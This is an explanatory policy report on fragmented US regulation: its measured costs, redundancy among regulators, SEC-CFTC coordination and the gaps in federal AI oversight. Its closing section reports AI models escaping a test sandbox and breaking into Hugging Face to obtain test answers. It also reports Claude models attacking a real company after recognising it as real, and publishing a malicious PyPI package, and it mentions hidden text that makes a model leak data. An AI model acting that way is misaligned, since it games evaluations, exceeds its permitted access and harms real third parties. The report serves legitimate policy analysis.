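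Word counts are a rough measure of an agency's power, since an agency can publish a great deal about a matter it barely controls. As a check, the researchers searched the Federal Register for companies' names and found that more agencies mentioned the companies with high scores.

### What fragmentation costs companies

The published article reports that fragmentation is associated with higher overheads and with lower productivity, profitability and growth. The figures below come from the 2022 working paper, which had the same number of observations, 60,573 company-years. Each figure is the change that followed a rise of one standard deviation in a company's score. The standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary, was about 0.03.

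| Outcome in the following year | Change |
|---|---|
| Overheads (selling, general and administrative costs) | Up by 3.8 per cent of a standard deviation, or about one cent per dollar of assets |
| Productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) | Down by 3.2 per cent of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation |
| Sales growth | About 4 percentage points lower |
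| Growth in assets | Between 5 and 6 percentage points lower |
| Close competitors newly listed on the stock market | 0.67 fewer |
| Close competitors in total | 6.1 fewer (the median company had 26) |

The effects on costs and productivity are small. Overheads averaged about 27 cents per dollar of assets, so an extra cent is noticeable but not severe. The effect on growth is much larger relative to average sales growth of about 11 per cent a year.

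The growth estimate also depends heavily on the statistical model. Sales grew by 12.9 per cent a year in the fifth of the sample with the lowest scores and by 9.5 per cent in the fifth with the highest. Scores in those two groups differ by about three standard deviations, but the model estimates a larger gap in growth for a single standard deviation, after adjusting for size, profitability and other differences between companies. The adjustments may well be right, but the raw figures suggest a much weaker effect.

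Fragmented industries may have fewer competitors because fragmentation keeps new companies out. A start-up, like a large company, needs someone who understands each agency's rules, but it has less revenue to pay for that expertise. Small companies were also more likely to leave a fragmented industry, according to the published article. This fits the complaints of small biotechnology firms, but the data cover only publicly traded companies, which excludes most start-ups.

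To test whether fragmentation caused these results, the researchers compared each company with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year. They also left out companies whose business had changed a lot. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova's 2026 summary of the article describes a further test, in which they matched companies' topics with Federal Register topics at random 1,000 times to check that the pattern was not due to chance.

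These precautions make coincidence an unlikely explanation, but they do less to rule out the possibility that regulators are responding to existing trouble. When a line of business starts to go wrong, several agencies may begin writing about it, and its companies may soon earn less whatever the agencies do. Around the 2008 crisis, for example, the Federal Reserve's output in the Federal Register rose by 130 per cent and the CFTC's by 520 per cent. Comparing companies within an industry removes the effect of a shock that hits the whole industry, but not of one that hits only the companies selling a particular product.

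A later study, described by Iftekhar Hasan and three colleagues in *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found that a rise of one standard deviation in fragmentation made a company about 22 per cent less likely to become a takeover target. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, average fragmentation fell, and companies with high fragmentation scores beforehand became more likely targets than their peers. This is somewhat better evidence that fragmentation deters takeovers, because the election result did not depend on any company's own troubles. But the new administration was cutting regulation in general, so buyers may have been responding to fewer rules rather than fewer regulators.

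The measure can also mislead when an agency withdraws. After the same election, fragmentation rose for endangered species and energy conservation. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that the main agencies had less money, which left the remaining oversight more widely spread. Suppose a lead agency publishes 900 words on a topic and another agency publishes 100, for a score of 0.18. If the lead agency cuts its output to 300 words and the other stays at 100, the score rises to 0.375. Companies' measured exposure to fragmentation about doubles, even though they face less regulation and no new regulator. The researchers allow for the total amount of text, which partly solves this problem.

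### Contradiction or repetition?

Fragmentation could be expensive because agencies ask for the same thing twice or for different things. The working paper gives a hypothetical example of two agencies that both want a company to track its pollution, one in metric units and the other in imperial. If both used metric, the company would only have to send the same figures twice. Because the units differ, it has to keep two sets of figures. In harder cases, it may not know how to satisfy both agencies at once.

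To separate the effects of repetition from those of contradiction, the researchers looked at documents that two or more agencies had written together. Agencies that draft a document jointly are unlikely to contradict each other in it, but a company may still have to deal with each of them. If repetition were the only problem, joint drafting would make little difference.

Among companies whose annual reports dealt mostly with topics on which regulators wrote rules jointly, fragmentation was less strongly linked to some outcomes. The link was weaker by about a fifth for overheads, almost half for lower profitability, and about a third for slower growth in assets. The differences for productivity and sales growth could not be distinguished from chance.

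This is a good reason to think that inconsistency is part of the cost. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also conclude that inconsistency matters more than duplication. That is harder to establish, because about four-fifths of the effect on overheads remained. Some of that remainder may be inconsistency, since even these topics include documents that one agency wrote alone. Agencies may also choose to write together mainly where they already agree.

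### Why agencies take on new topics

The published article also examined why agencies move into one another's fields. Using records of federal employees, it found that staff were more likely to be promoted when their agency expanded into topics outside its core expertise. An executive summary of *Regulatory Fragmentation* on Volkova's website concludes that promotion incentives contribute to fragmentation.

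This account is almost the opposite of Buzbee's regulatory commons, in which an agency that takes on a shared problem does the work and gets little in return. Each account may be true of different problems. Officials might expand into subjects that bring budgets and attention, and avoid technical ones that would mostly bring them enemies.

The finding also has a more innocent explanation. When Congress gives an agency a new duty, the agency needs managers to run it and will promote some of its staff. Expansion is also not always harmful. The New York Fed analysts who worried about AIG in August 2008 were outside their usual territory, and they understood the danger better than AIG's official supervisor did.

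### Harms that company accounts leave out

A company's annual accounts show what it spends on satisfying a second agency, but not the accidents that the agency prevented. Most of the benefit of preventing accidents goes to customers, workers and taxpayers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues accept that their results do not settle whether federal regulation works.

The data also omit regulatory gaps, because a topic counts only if agencies publish something about it. A market that every agency ignores adds nothing to anyone's score, and companies in it may be profitable for years, as AIG's swap business was until 2007.

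Some of what companies lose when oversight is fragmented may be a gain for the public. The researchers found that companies spent less on lobbying when their oversight was more fragmented, probably because it was less clear whom to lobby. Companies with fewer regulators, they write, "find it easier to capture the relevant regulators". If that is right, fragmentation reduces companies' influence over their own regulation. Lower spending is only indirect evidence of this, however, since companies can also work through trade associations or the courts.

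### The case for a second regulator

The political scientist Martin Landau opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) by describing a flight he had taken. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, but the pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". Reformers who try to remove every duplicate function from government may be removing the backups it needs when something fails. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) extended the argument to rival public agencies, with evidence from public transport in American cities.

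A second agency acts as a backup and makes regulatory capture harder. Because agencies have ambitions and can watch one another, it may also work harder when it has a rival, or try a different policy that others can copy. Legislators gain another source of information too. A congressional committee that hears from only one regulator that a bank is sound has little to compare that report with, but if a second regulator disagrees, the committee at least knows where to ask questions.

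Congress used this reasoning in parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. In *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, Gersen (2013) describes provisions that let the SEC and the CFTC each enforce rules written by the other. He notes that this seems at first to make enforcement more likely, because a company that breaks a rule escapes enforcement only if neither agency acts.

Gersen also distinguishes whether agencies share power from whether their powers cover the whole field. Congress can create both an overlap and a gap in the same law. In the early 1990s, for instance, no federal agency had power over insurers' swap affiliates, and removing an overlap among bank regulators would not have changed that.

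Whether a second agency helps also depends on what the first one wants. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models agencies that have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work. Adding an agency can bring policy closer to what politicians want when no existing agency shares their aims, but it helps less when one already does. Redundancy can also be unnecessary if politicians can take away an agency's jurisdiction, presumably because the threat is enough to make the agency comply.

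By that reasoning, a second supervisor would have been most valuable over an agency like the OTS, which depended on fees from the companies it supervised. Congress abolished the OTS only after the crisis, so the threat of abolition had done little good beforehand.

### When two agencies are worse than one

Suppose an agency working alone misses a danger 20 per cent of the time. If a second agency is just as good and makes its mistakes independently, both miss the danger 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of the time. But suppose each relies on the other, does less work and so misses the danger half the time. Even if their mistakes are still independent, both now miss it 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, of the time, so the public would be safer with one agency working alone.

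If a sole agency fails 20 per cent of the time, two agencies whose mistakes are independent match it when each fails about 45 per cent of the time, since 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.2. Below that rate, the two together protect people better, even if each is much more careless than the sole agency.

Two agencies' errors are often not independent. Suppose that both agencies miss one danger in ten because they share a mistaken belief, and that each independently misses 11 per cent of the rest. Each agency then misses about 20 per cent of dangers overall, and about 11 per cent escape both, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were independent.

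| Arrangement | Each agency misses | Dangers that escape everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 20% | 20% |
| Two agencies, independent mistakes | 20% | 4% |
| Two agencies with a shared blind spot | 20% | 11% |
| Two agencies that rely on each other | 50% | 25% |

The political scientist Scott Sagan described similar problems in a study of security at nuclear sites, where he asked whether adding guards might reduce security. Guards may all fail for the same reason, each may leave the work to the others, or the people in charge may feel so safe that they take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper, also finds that adding backup can make a system less reliable because of free-riding, even if the backup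 costs nothing.

Guards at a gate are only loosely comparable with federal agencies, but legal scholars have raised the same concern about agencies. Freeman and Rossi cite Jason Marisam's argument that when Congress gives several agencies the same power, the most common result is that some of them do not use it. Camacho and Glicksman suggest that more overlap might have restrained AIG, but that depends on whether a second supervisor would have done its own checking and held different beliefs. In 1998 the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC agreed about swaps, and a fourth official who shared their view would have added no protection.

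Even when a second regulator works as a backup, it can block safe products that the first would have approved. If a product needs approval from two agencies and each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe products, independently of the other, together they block 19 per cent of safe products. They would block fewer if the second agency could inspect products and raise the alarm but could not block a product by itself.

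Freeman and Rossi quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson's remark that there are "good" and "bad" redundancies, and add that they are hard to tell apart. A second agency adds more protection if it has its own information, a different mission and some reason to act without waiting for the first. Agencies that differ in these ways are also the most likely to make inconsistent demands, so some of the cost that Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured may be hard to remove without losing the protection.

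### Britain's single regulator

If the agencies were merged, they could no longer contradict or rely on one another. Britain tried this on a large scale. In 1997 a new Labour government announced it would combine about ten financial regulators and move bank supervision out of the Bank of England, the central bank. The new Financial Services Authority (FSA) had full powers from December 2001 over banks, insurers, securities firms and investment advisers. It could examine a whole financial group, which no American agency could do.

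Northern Rock, a Newcastle mortgage bank, had grown quickly by borrowing from other financial institutions and selling packages of its mortgages to investors. When these funding markets froze in August 2007, it began to run out of cash. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and customers queued for days to withdraw their savings. The run ended only after the government guaranteed deposits. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

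The FSA did not supervise Northern Rock well, even though it had clear authority over the bank and no other supervisor to leave the work to. Supervision of an ordinary British bank would have scored close to zero on the measure of regulatory fragmentation used by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. Yet the FSA's internal review found that its staff had kept poor records of their meetings with Northern Rock and had allowed up to three years between full risk assessments. For part of that time, the bank's supervisors belonged to departments that dealt mainly with insurers. In June 2007, weeks before the markets froze, the FSA approved the bank's use of its own risk models, which reduced the capital it had to hold.

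Northern Rock is an imperfect test of a single regulator, because the FSA shared responsibility for crises with two other bodies. Under a memorandum of understanding, the FSA supervised individual firms, the Bank of England watched over the financial system as a whole, and the Treasury decided when to use public money. Heavy reliance on short-term markets was a concern for both the FSA and the Bank of England, because it weakened the individual bank and, since other banks did the same, threatened the system. A parliamentary committee that investigated the run blamed the FSA for its supervision, but also criticised the lack of clear leadership among the three bodies.

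Other causes had little to do with how many regulators Britain had. Deposit insurance fully covered only the first £2,000 of a customer's savings and 90 per cent of the next £33,000, so customers with larger savings had good reason to join the queue. Canada also had one main supervisor for the soundness of its banks, and none of its large banks failed in the crisis, which suggests that a single regulator can work. But merging regulators does not ensure that the staff will examine the right risks, and it removes the other agency that might have noticed what they missed.

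Parliament split the FSA in 2013. A new authority within the Bank of England became responsible for the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority became responsible for how financial firms treat their customers. The split is by regulatory purpose rather than product type, so neither agency's role depends on whether a contract counts as a security or a future. But a large bank now answers to both agencies, and a rule that makes it safer may make its products worse for customers. Parliament therefore gave the two agencies a legal duty to coordinate.

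## Tools for coordination and what they can achieve

There are several ways to get separate agencies to work together, including a legal duty to coordinate like the one Parliament placed on Britain's two financial regulators. Freeman and Rossi sort the tools used in the United States into consultation, agreements, joint policymaking and White House supervision. The table divides these categories further, adds informal contact and merger, and lists the tools roughly from least to most binding.

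| Tool | Who can start it | Who can block it | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Any official | Anyone who stops taking part | Missing information | Serious disagreement |
| Memorandum of understanding | The agencies; Congress or the President can ask for one | Either agency, by ignoring or ending it | Missing information, duplicated inspections | Legal gaps, conflicting statutes |
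| Duty to consult | Congress, or the President for executive agencies | Usually nobody, unless the law requires consent | Missing information | An agency that listens and then carries on regardless |
| Lead agency | Congress, the President or the agencies | Other agencies that keep their own vetoes | Duplication, delay | Disagreement over the decision itself |
| Joint rule | The agencies, Congress or the President | Any agency that has to sign, or a court | Inconsistent rules | Legal gaps, later changes of policy |
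| Standing council | Congress or the President | Its members, by voting against action or ignoring advice | Missing information, neglect of shared risks | Legal gaps, unless Congress gives it new powers |
| White House review | The President | White House staff, who can hold up a rule | Inconsistent rules | Risks on which no agency has drafted a rule |
| Merger | Congress | Committees, agencies and industries that prefer the old structure | Inconsistent rules, split responsibility | Poor supervision, legal gaps |

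### Informal contact and consultation

Much coordination is informal. Freeman and Rossi mention a group of officials from several departments who had met over lunch for 25 years to discuss problems their agencies shared. Such contact takes little effort, but it depends on the people involved, and outsiders can rarely tell what they agreed.

Congress can require more. Its laws on pesticides, energy and mining give an outside agency varying degrees of influence:

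- **Permission to ask.** EPA "may consult" any other agency before it registers a pesticide, which it could probably have done anyway.
- **A public answer.** EPA must ask the agriculture and health secretaries for their views before it issues rules under the pesticide law. If they reply in writing within 30 days, it must publish their comments and its response.
- **A presumption.** The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams, can reject certain recommendations from other agencies only if it finds that they conflict with the law.
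- **Consent.** The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal mining waste unless EPA agrees.

A duty to answer another regulator in public seems especially useful for the small burden it imposes. It gives nobody a veto, but it puts the agency's reasons on record, where a court can examine them. If EPA had owed FDA such an answer in 1998, it might have had to explain how farmers would keep StarLink maize out of human food.

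### Choosing a lead agency

A company that wants to build a power line across federal land may need permits from several agencies. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate them. The next year nine agencies signed a memorandum that made the department the lead, but companies still had to go from one agency to the next.

The agencies negotiated a new agreement in 2009, with a White House office taking part. This time, the lead for lines on federal land was whichever department managed most of that land, Interior or Agriculture, and the energy commission led for other lines. The agencies also agreed to deadlines and one shared file. Freeman and Rossi conclude that reluctant agencies may need a central coordinator. The first arrangement may also have failed because the Department of Energy was responsible for the timetable but did not manage the land. The biotechnology coordination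 office proposed in Congress could have the same problem if it can convene regulators but cannot make them decide.

### Three agreements between the SEC and the CFTC

The Shad-Johnson Accord divided jurisdiction between the SEC and the CFTC but set no procedure for handling products near the boundary. The two agencies signed a memorandum on such products in March 2008, a few weeks before the Treasury proposed merging the agencies, and have replaced it twice.

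| | 2008 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | New products with features of both securities and futures | Swaps, which Congress had divided between the agencies in 2010 | Crypto assets, other new products, and firms registered with both agencies |
| Main content | Permanent contacts, shared information, principles for reviewing new products | Updated coordination and wider sharing of information, especially about swaps | Joint definitions, shared data, coordinated examinations and enforcement |
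| What became of it | Replaced in 2018 | Replaced in 2026 | In force, but either agency can end it |

Later in 2008 the two commissions allowed options and futures on shares in a fund that held gold. The shares were securities and gold is a commodity, so exchanges had needed both agencies to cooperate. A memorandum can solve this kind of problem because each agency already had the power to approve the products and lacked only a routine for approving them jointly.

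SEC chairman Paul Atkins and CFTC chairman Michael Selig signed the current agreement on 11 March 2026. The SEC and CFTC's *Memorandum of Understanding* commits them to reject a "turf war" mentality and sets out how their staff should work together:

- **Shared data.** Each agency agrees to supply data on request about matters that concern both. They also plan to give each other direct access to the databases that record swap trades.
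- **Joint examinations.** Some firms register with both agencies, for example as brokers in both securities and futures. If both plan to examine such a firm, they will consider doing it together, and they will exchange findings.
- **Early notice.** Each will try to warn the other about planned rules, enforcement actions and proposals to trade novel derivatives or crypto assets.
- **Joint definitions.** They will clarify what counts as which product through joint interpretations and rules.
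- **Enforcement.** If both might have jurisdiction over a case, they will try to consult at the start of the investigation, so that a firm does not face conflicting orders over the same conduct.

The early notice may be short, because licensed exchanges can certify their own new contracts and the CFTC itself may get only a day's warning.

The commitments are also weaker than a summary suggests. Under the general provisions, the memorandum creates no "legally binding obligations" and nobody can enforce it. All information sharing is "at the sole discretion of each Party", which largely undoes the promise to supply data on request. Nothing in the agreement "alters, expands, or limits" either agency's authority or jurisdiction. The two chairmen settle any dispute about how it works, with no one else to decide if they disagree, and either agency can withdraw on 30 days' notice.

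The clause on jurisdiction is simply realistic, given the Seventh Circuit's 1982 ruling on the Accord, but Congress could have made sharing compulsory instead of leaving it to the clauses on information.

The chairmen also used the memorandum to set a direction for policy, endorsing a "minimum effective dose" of regulation and a route to approval for "super-apps", which would combine several financial services. Agencies can coordinate to regulate less as easily as to regulate more. Freeman and Rossi warn that agencies might collude to get around what Congress wanted, and they suggest that legislators watch for it.

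### What has followed since March 2026

After their joint interpretation on crypto assets, the SEC and CFTC asked in June for public comment on three further subjects, including the data that firms report about swaps (*Newsfile SEC Press Digest*, 2026) and the collateral that traders must post when they hold both shares and derivatives (Law360, *SEC, CFTC Seek Input To Align Portfolio Margining Rules*). A trader whose positions offset each other may have to post more collateral than the combined risk justifies if each set of rules covers only one side.

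The third subject was the definition of a swap. In their *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of “Swap” and “Security-Based Swap”* (2026), the agencies asked, for instance, how to treat a contract that pays out on changes in the membership of a small share index rather than its value. They also asked when an event "directly affects" a company's finances, which can put a contract on that event under the SEC. A missed debt payment clearly does, but it is unclear whether a chief executive's resignation does.

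The law firm Baker Botts considers this the most concrete work on definitions to come out of the memorandum, but notes that it is not even a proposed rule. The agencies' 2012 definitions still apply. Sidley's *Investment Funds Update* (2026) says the agencies knew when they wrote those definitions that the wording might cover contracts nobody had treated as swaps before, and that they declined to settle every such question.

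Agreement between the agencies does not stop others from going to court. That June the futures exchange operator CME sued the CFTC over perpetual futures, which have no expiry date and involve continuing payments between the two sides. CME argues that the CFTC wrongly treated them as futures rather than swaps. Unchained's *CFTC and SEC Seek Comment on Defining Swaps* (2026) notes that a judge and the two agencies could therefore answer the same question separately.

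In October the CFTC proposed a rule that would define certain event contracts as swaps, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The proposal supports the agency's claim to exclusive jurisdiction over prediction markets (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). The states are not parties to the memorandum, so it offers no way to settle their jurisdictional dispute with the agency.

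So far the agencies have produced more questions than rules. The law firm Foley expects the memorandum's effect to depend on the rules and guidance that follow. Signing memoranda is easier than writing rules. By November the SEC had signed another with the National Futures Association, the futures industry's self-regulatory body, and the CFTC had signed one with USDA (Newsroom America).

### A joint rule for cars

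A joint rule binds companies like any other regulation, and the agencies that issued it have to go through a public procedure to change it. Agencies rarely issue joint rules. Freeman and Rossi count 139 in 2010, or 3.9 per cent of that year's total.

Their main example is the 2010 rule on cars. Carmakers faced three sets of standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the transport department, set fuel economy standards in miles per gallon. EPA was about to limit greenhouse gases in grams per mile. California had its own greenhouse gas limits, which 13 other states had adopted.

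The two federal agencies were regulating nearly the same thing. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8,900 grams of carbon dioxide, so a car that gets 35.5 miles to the gallon emits about 250 grams a mile. But their statutes differed. EPA could give carmakers credit for better air conditioning, which the highway agency could not easily do. The highway agency let companies pay fines instead of meeting its standard, as some European makers of fast cars did, but EPA had no power to offer that choice. The agencies also used different computer models to estimate what new technology would cost.

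President Obama announced in May 2009 that EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would write the standards together. Their staff met regularly, often daily, and formed joint technical teams. EPA's final rule required an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide a mile by 2016, equivalent to 35.5 miles per gallon if met entirely through fuel economy. NHTSA set its fuel economy standard at 34.1 miles per gallon because automakers could meet part of EPA's target by improving air conditioning. The standards differed, but automakers could meet both with a single fleet.

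The agencies also agreed on common tests, a single set of reports and the same time limits for saving and borrowing credits. They gave small-volume manufacturers a temporary alternative to fines. California accepted cars that met the federal standards, and the large carmakers promised not to sue. GAO found that each agency had significant input into both standards.

Freeman worked on several of the initiatives the article describes while at the White House in 2009 and 2010, so she is well informed about them but not detached. The conditions were also unusually good, because the President wanted a deal, both agencies answered to him, and the industry badly wanted one national standard.

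Joint rule-making removed a conflict between the two agencies, but it could not bind the next administration. In 2020, under President Trump, the same agencies jointly weakened the standards for later model years. Under President Biden they went back to issuing separate rules, and in February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for cars altogether.

Joint rules can be very slow when several independent agencies have to agree, because each agency can delay the rules or ask for something to be removed. The Dodd-Frank Act required six financial regulators to write joint rules on bonuses by 2011, and in 2024 the rules were still at the proposal stage. A 2022 law required common standards for the data that financial firms report. The agencies finished those standards in June 2026 (Traders Magazine, *SEC Establishes Joint Data Standards*, 2026), after dropping a proposed common identifier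 for financial instruments (Natale and Malakian, *US regulators remove FIGI proposal from joint FDTA rules*, 2026).

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to identify risks that no single financial regulator was watching. The Treasury secretary chairs it. The other nine voting members are an independent insurance expert and the heads of eight agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

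It has three main powers that bear on divided authority:

1. **Assigning a supervisor.** By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary, it can put a large financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve.
2. **Pressing an agency to act.** It can recommend stricter rules to a financial regulator, which must then adopt them or explain in writing why not.
3. **Hearing disputes.** It can recommend how to settle a quarrel over jurisdiction between its members.

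The statute makes the council's recommendation in such a dispute non-binding, so Freeman and Rossi overstate its power when they describe it as an arbiter.

The council used its first power to place four companies under Federal Reserve supervision: AIG, Prudential and GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned the council's decision, partly because the council had not considered what supervision would cost the company. The council released the other three between 2016 and 2018.

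The council's second power, to recommend changes publicly, may have had more effect on money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts and which had suffered a run in 2008. In August 2012, the SEC's chairman could not get enough votes for reform. That November, the council proposed to recommend changes, and the SEC adopted its own reforms in 2014. The SEC might have acted eventually without the council, but the threat of a public recommendation gave it a reason to return to reform.

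Congress gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council the legal authority to assign a supervisor to a company. That power could have dealt directly with a company like AIG before 2008, and it makes the council more useful than a meeting of regulators would be. The biotechnology committee of the 1980s also brought regulators together, but it relied on their existing powers and collapsed when they disagreed. Britain's forum of digital regulators also relies on its members' existing powers.

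### White House review and merger

Under a 1993 executive order, staff in the White House budget office review important draft rules from executive agencies. They circulate each draft to other agencies, which can object before the public sees it. Freeman and Rossi note that these comments often arrive after the agency writing the rule has made up its mind, and they doubt that the office puts much effort into coordination.

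Independent commissions such as the SEC and the CFTC did not have to submit their rules for White House review until President Trump extended the requirement to them in February 2025. The CFTC sent its crypto market rules to the White House on 17 September 2026, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed (2026), *The CFTC Just Handed Its Crypto Rules to the White House*). About two weeks later it sent two proposals on the definition of a swap (Lucy (2026), *CFTC files two 'swap' definition change rules to White House*), and it published the one on event contracts on 9 October. A review of about a week leaves other agencies little time to study a proposal.

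Unlike a memorandum, central review gives someone the power to end a dispute, but it also lets one person's view prevail everywhere. If central review had covered the CFTC in 1998, Brooksley Born's opponents would have had a formal way to stop her questions about swaps before she published them.

Merger goes further still, and only Congress can carry out a large one. Congress left the SEC and the CFTC separate in 2010 despite the Treasury's proposal to merge them. It created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 from activities spread across more than 40 agencies, but only after the attacks of September 2001 made that politically possible. GAO found in 2009 that disputes over drug investigations persisted, including between the new department and outside agencies, and that these disputes could lead to duplicated work and endanger officers.

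### Does coordination improve regulation?

Freeman and Rossi judge the tools by their efficiency, effectiveness and accountability. Efficiency covers the costs to agencies and companies. Effectiveness covers the quality of decisions and how easily firms can capture agencies or play them off against each other. Accountability depends on whether Congress and the public can see who made a decision and hold the decision-makers to their legal duties. Freeman and Rossi conclude that coordination will often improve all three, but they rely on examples and do not measure results.

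One objection to coordination is that it takes time. Proponents reply that this time should be weighed against the conflicts that would otherwise come later, when each side has more to defend. This is persuasive for the car standards, where two incompatible rules would have been expensive for years, but less so for a small overlap that might never cause trouble.

Coordination can also hide who made a decision. Agencies often do not publish their memoranda, seldom invite comments on them and rarely have to defend them in court. Joint rules are much more open, because the agencies must publish a draft and respond to criticism.

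A third danger is that one agency will silence another's view. Freeman and Rossi accept that a powerful agency may dominate, but they think compromise is more likely. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets fits that expectation poorly. Its four members reached a common position on swaps in 1999, but only after Born, the one member who disagreed, had left office.

Cooperation between regulators can reduce the protection that a second regulator adds. Two agencies that each miss a danger 20 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both miss it only 4 per cent of the time. If they instead rely on one joint examination that is no better than either agency's own, they miss it 20 per cent of the time. A joint team may well do better, because its members know different things. Still, examining separately and then sharing findings preserves more of the protection, though it costs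 the firm more.

### Matching the tool to the failure

The best tool depends on the type of failure. Several supervisors each saw part of AIG, and a working agreement to share data could have helped them see the whole company. A lead agency or a joint examination can spare a firm from answering the same questions twice. Inconsistent rules need a joint rule or someone with the authority to choose between them. When several agencies could deal with a risk but each leaves it to the others, a council or the President can at least make one of them responsible.

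These tools cannot help when the law gives no agency the power to act, because cooperating agencies can combine only the powers they already have. If neither of two agencies can require a company to hold capital, signing an agreement does not give them that power, and the company could ask a court to strike down any order that assumed it did. The memorandum that the SEC and the CFTC signed in 2008, six months before AIG collapsed, could not have helped with AIG's swaps because the 2000 Act had left neither agency with the power to supervise them.

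Crypto assets now pose the same problem. The CFTC can pursue fraud in ordinary purchases of crypto assets that are not securities, but it has no general power to license the platforms where people buy them. The Clarity Act, a bill that would give it that power, had stalled in Congress by September 2026. In October the CFTC proposed rules for crypto trades made with borrowed money, a part of the market where it already claims authority, according to Law360's *CFTC Floats Framework For Crypto Cos. Offering Leverage*. If the SEC and the CFTC agree that an asset is not a security, the SEC's rules no longer apply to ordinary purchases of it, but the CFTC gains no power to replace them.

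## AI in the United States: existing agencies, state laws and federal proposals

Congress has not given any agency general power over AI models, just as it has not given the CFTC general power over crypto trading. American regulators can do a good deal about particular uses of AI, but much less about the abilities of the most capable models, often called frontier models, before anyone has chosen a use for them.

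### Uses and capabilities

Software that looks for tumours in scans is a medical device because federal law defines devices largely by their intended use, so FDA can review it whether programmers wrote its rules by hand or trained a model. A bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant its main reasons, and may not discriminate by race or sex, even if a model made the decision. In both cases, the law applies because of what the software is used for, and the agency already knows the field.

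Skill at finding software flaws has no such trigger. A model acquires it in training, along with other programming skills. Security staff can use it to repair programs, and thieves can use it to break into them. The developer may not know how skilled the model is until its staff test it, when no medical device or loan is involved and there is often no customer.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, separate the companies that develop models from those that build them into products. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as faked campaign videos and biased hiring software. The label "AI legislation" doesn't show which companies each law binds or what harm it addresses. An employer can check whether its hiring software rejects too many women, but a developer is better placed to discover that a model can break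 into a power station's computers, because it has the model first. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that rules aimed further up the supply chain are blunter. For instance, a ban on training models to find software flaws would also keep those models from defenders.

Sector regulators also see only the products in their own field. Suppose a hospital's scan reader, a bank's loan system and a power company's maintenance software all use the same model, and hidden text in a document can make that model leak data. Each regulator might find the fault in one product and act against it, but only the developer can repair the model. AIG's supervisors similarly each saw only one part of the group. But AIG's danger came from a single company's debts, while this fault would appear in every product built on the model, though one repair by the developer could reach them all.

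### What federal bodies can do

Several federal bodies test frontier models, give advice about them or police the companies that make them. Their powers over a developer differ widely:

| Body | Role | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Tests models and writes guidance | None to demand a model; developers take part by agreement |
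| Energy Department | Helps developers test whether models reveal nuclear weapons knowledge | Controls classified nuclear information, but not models in general |
| CISA | Advises on cyber security and collects reports of attacks | No specific power over AI models |
| Commerce Department's export office | Licenses exports of advanced chips | Can refuse an export, but not order a safety test |
| Defense Department | Buys AI services | Can set conditions in its contracts |
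| Justice Department | Prosecutes computer crime | Can charge people who intentionally break into computers |
| FTC | Investigates unfair or deceptive conduct | Can demand documents and testimony, and sue |

CAISI comes closest to a specialist regulator. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It can publish a worrying test result, but it has no power of its own to make a developer delay a release.

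In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Like the FCC's classification of broadband, the requirement depended on one administration's use of an old statute, and the next administration was able to reverse it.

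The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law by September 2026, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local noted. The gap is mainly legal, like the one around insurers' swap affiliates in the early 1990s. A memorandum of understanding among these bodies could help them share test results, but it would not give any of them the authority to stop a dangerous release.

### Break-ins during safety tests

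On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revealed that its models had done it during an internal test of their hacking skills. The test was meant to run in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet, but the models escaped through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

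OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Anthropic's Claude models that they had no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic found three incidents in July and a fourth in August:

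- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of data. Its written reasoning eventually recognised the company as real, but it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude used login details from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
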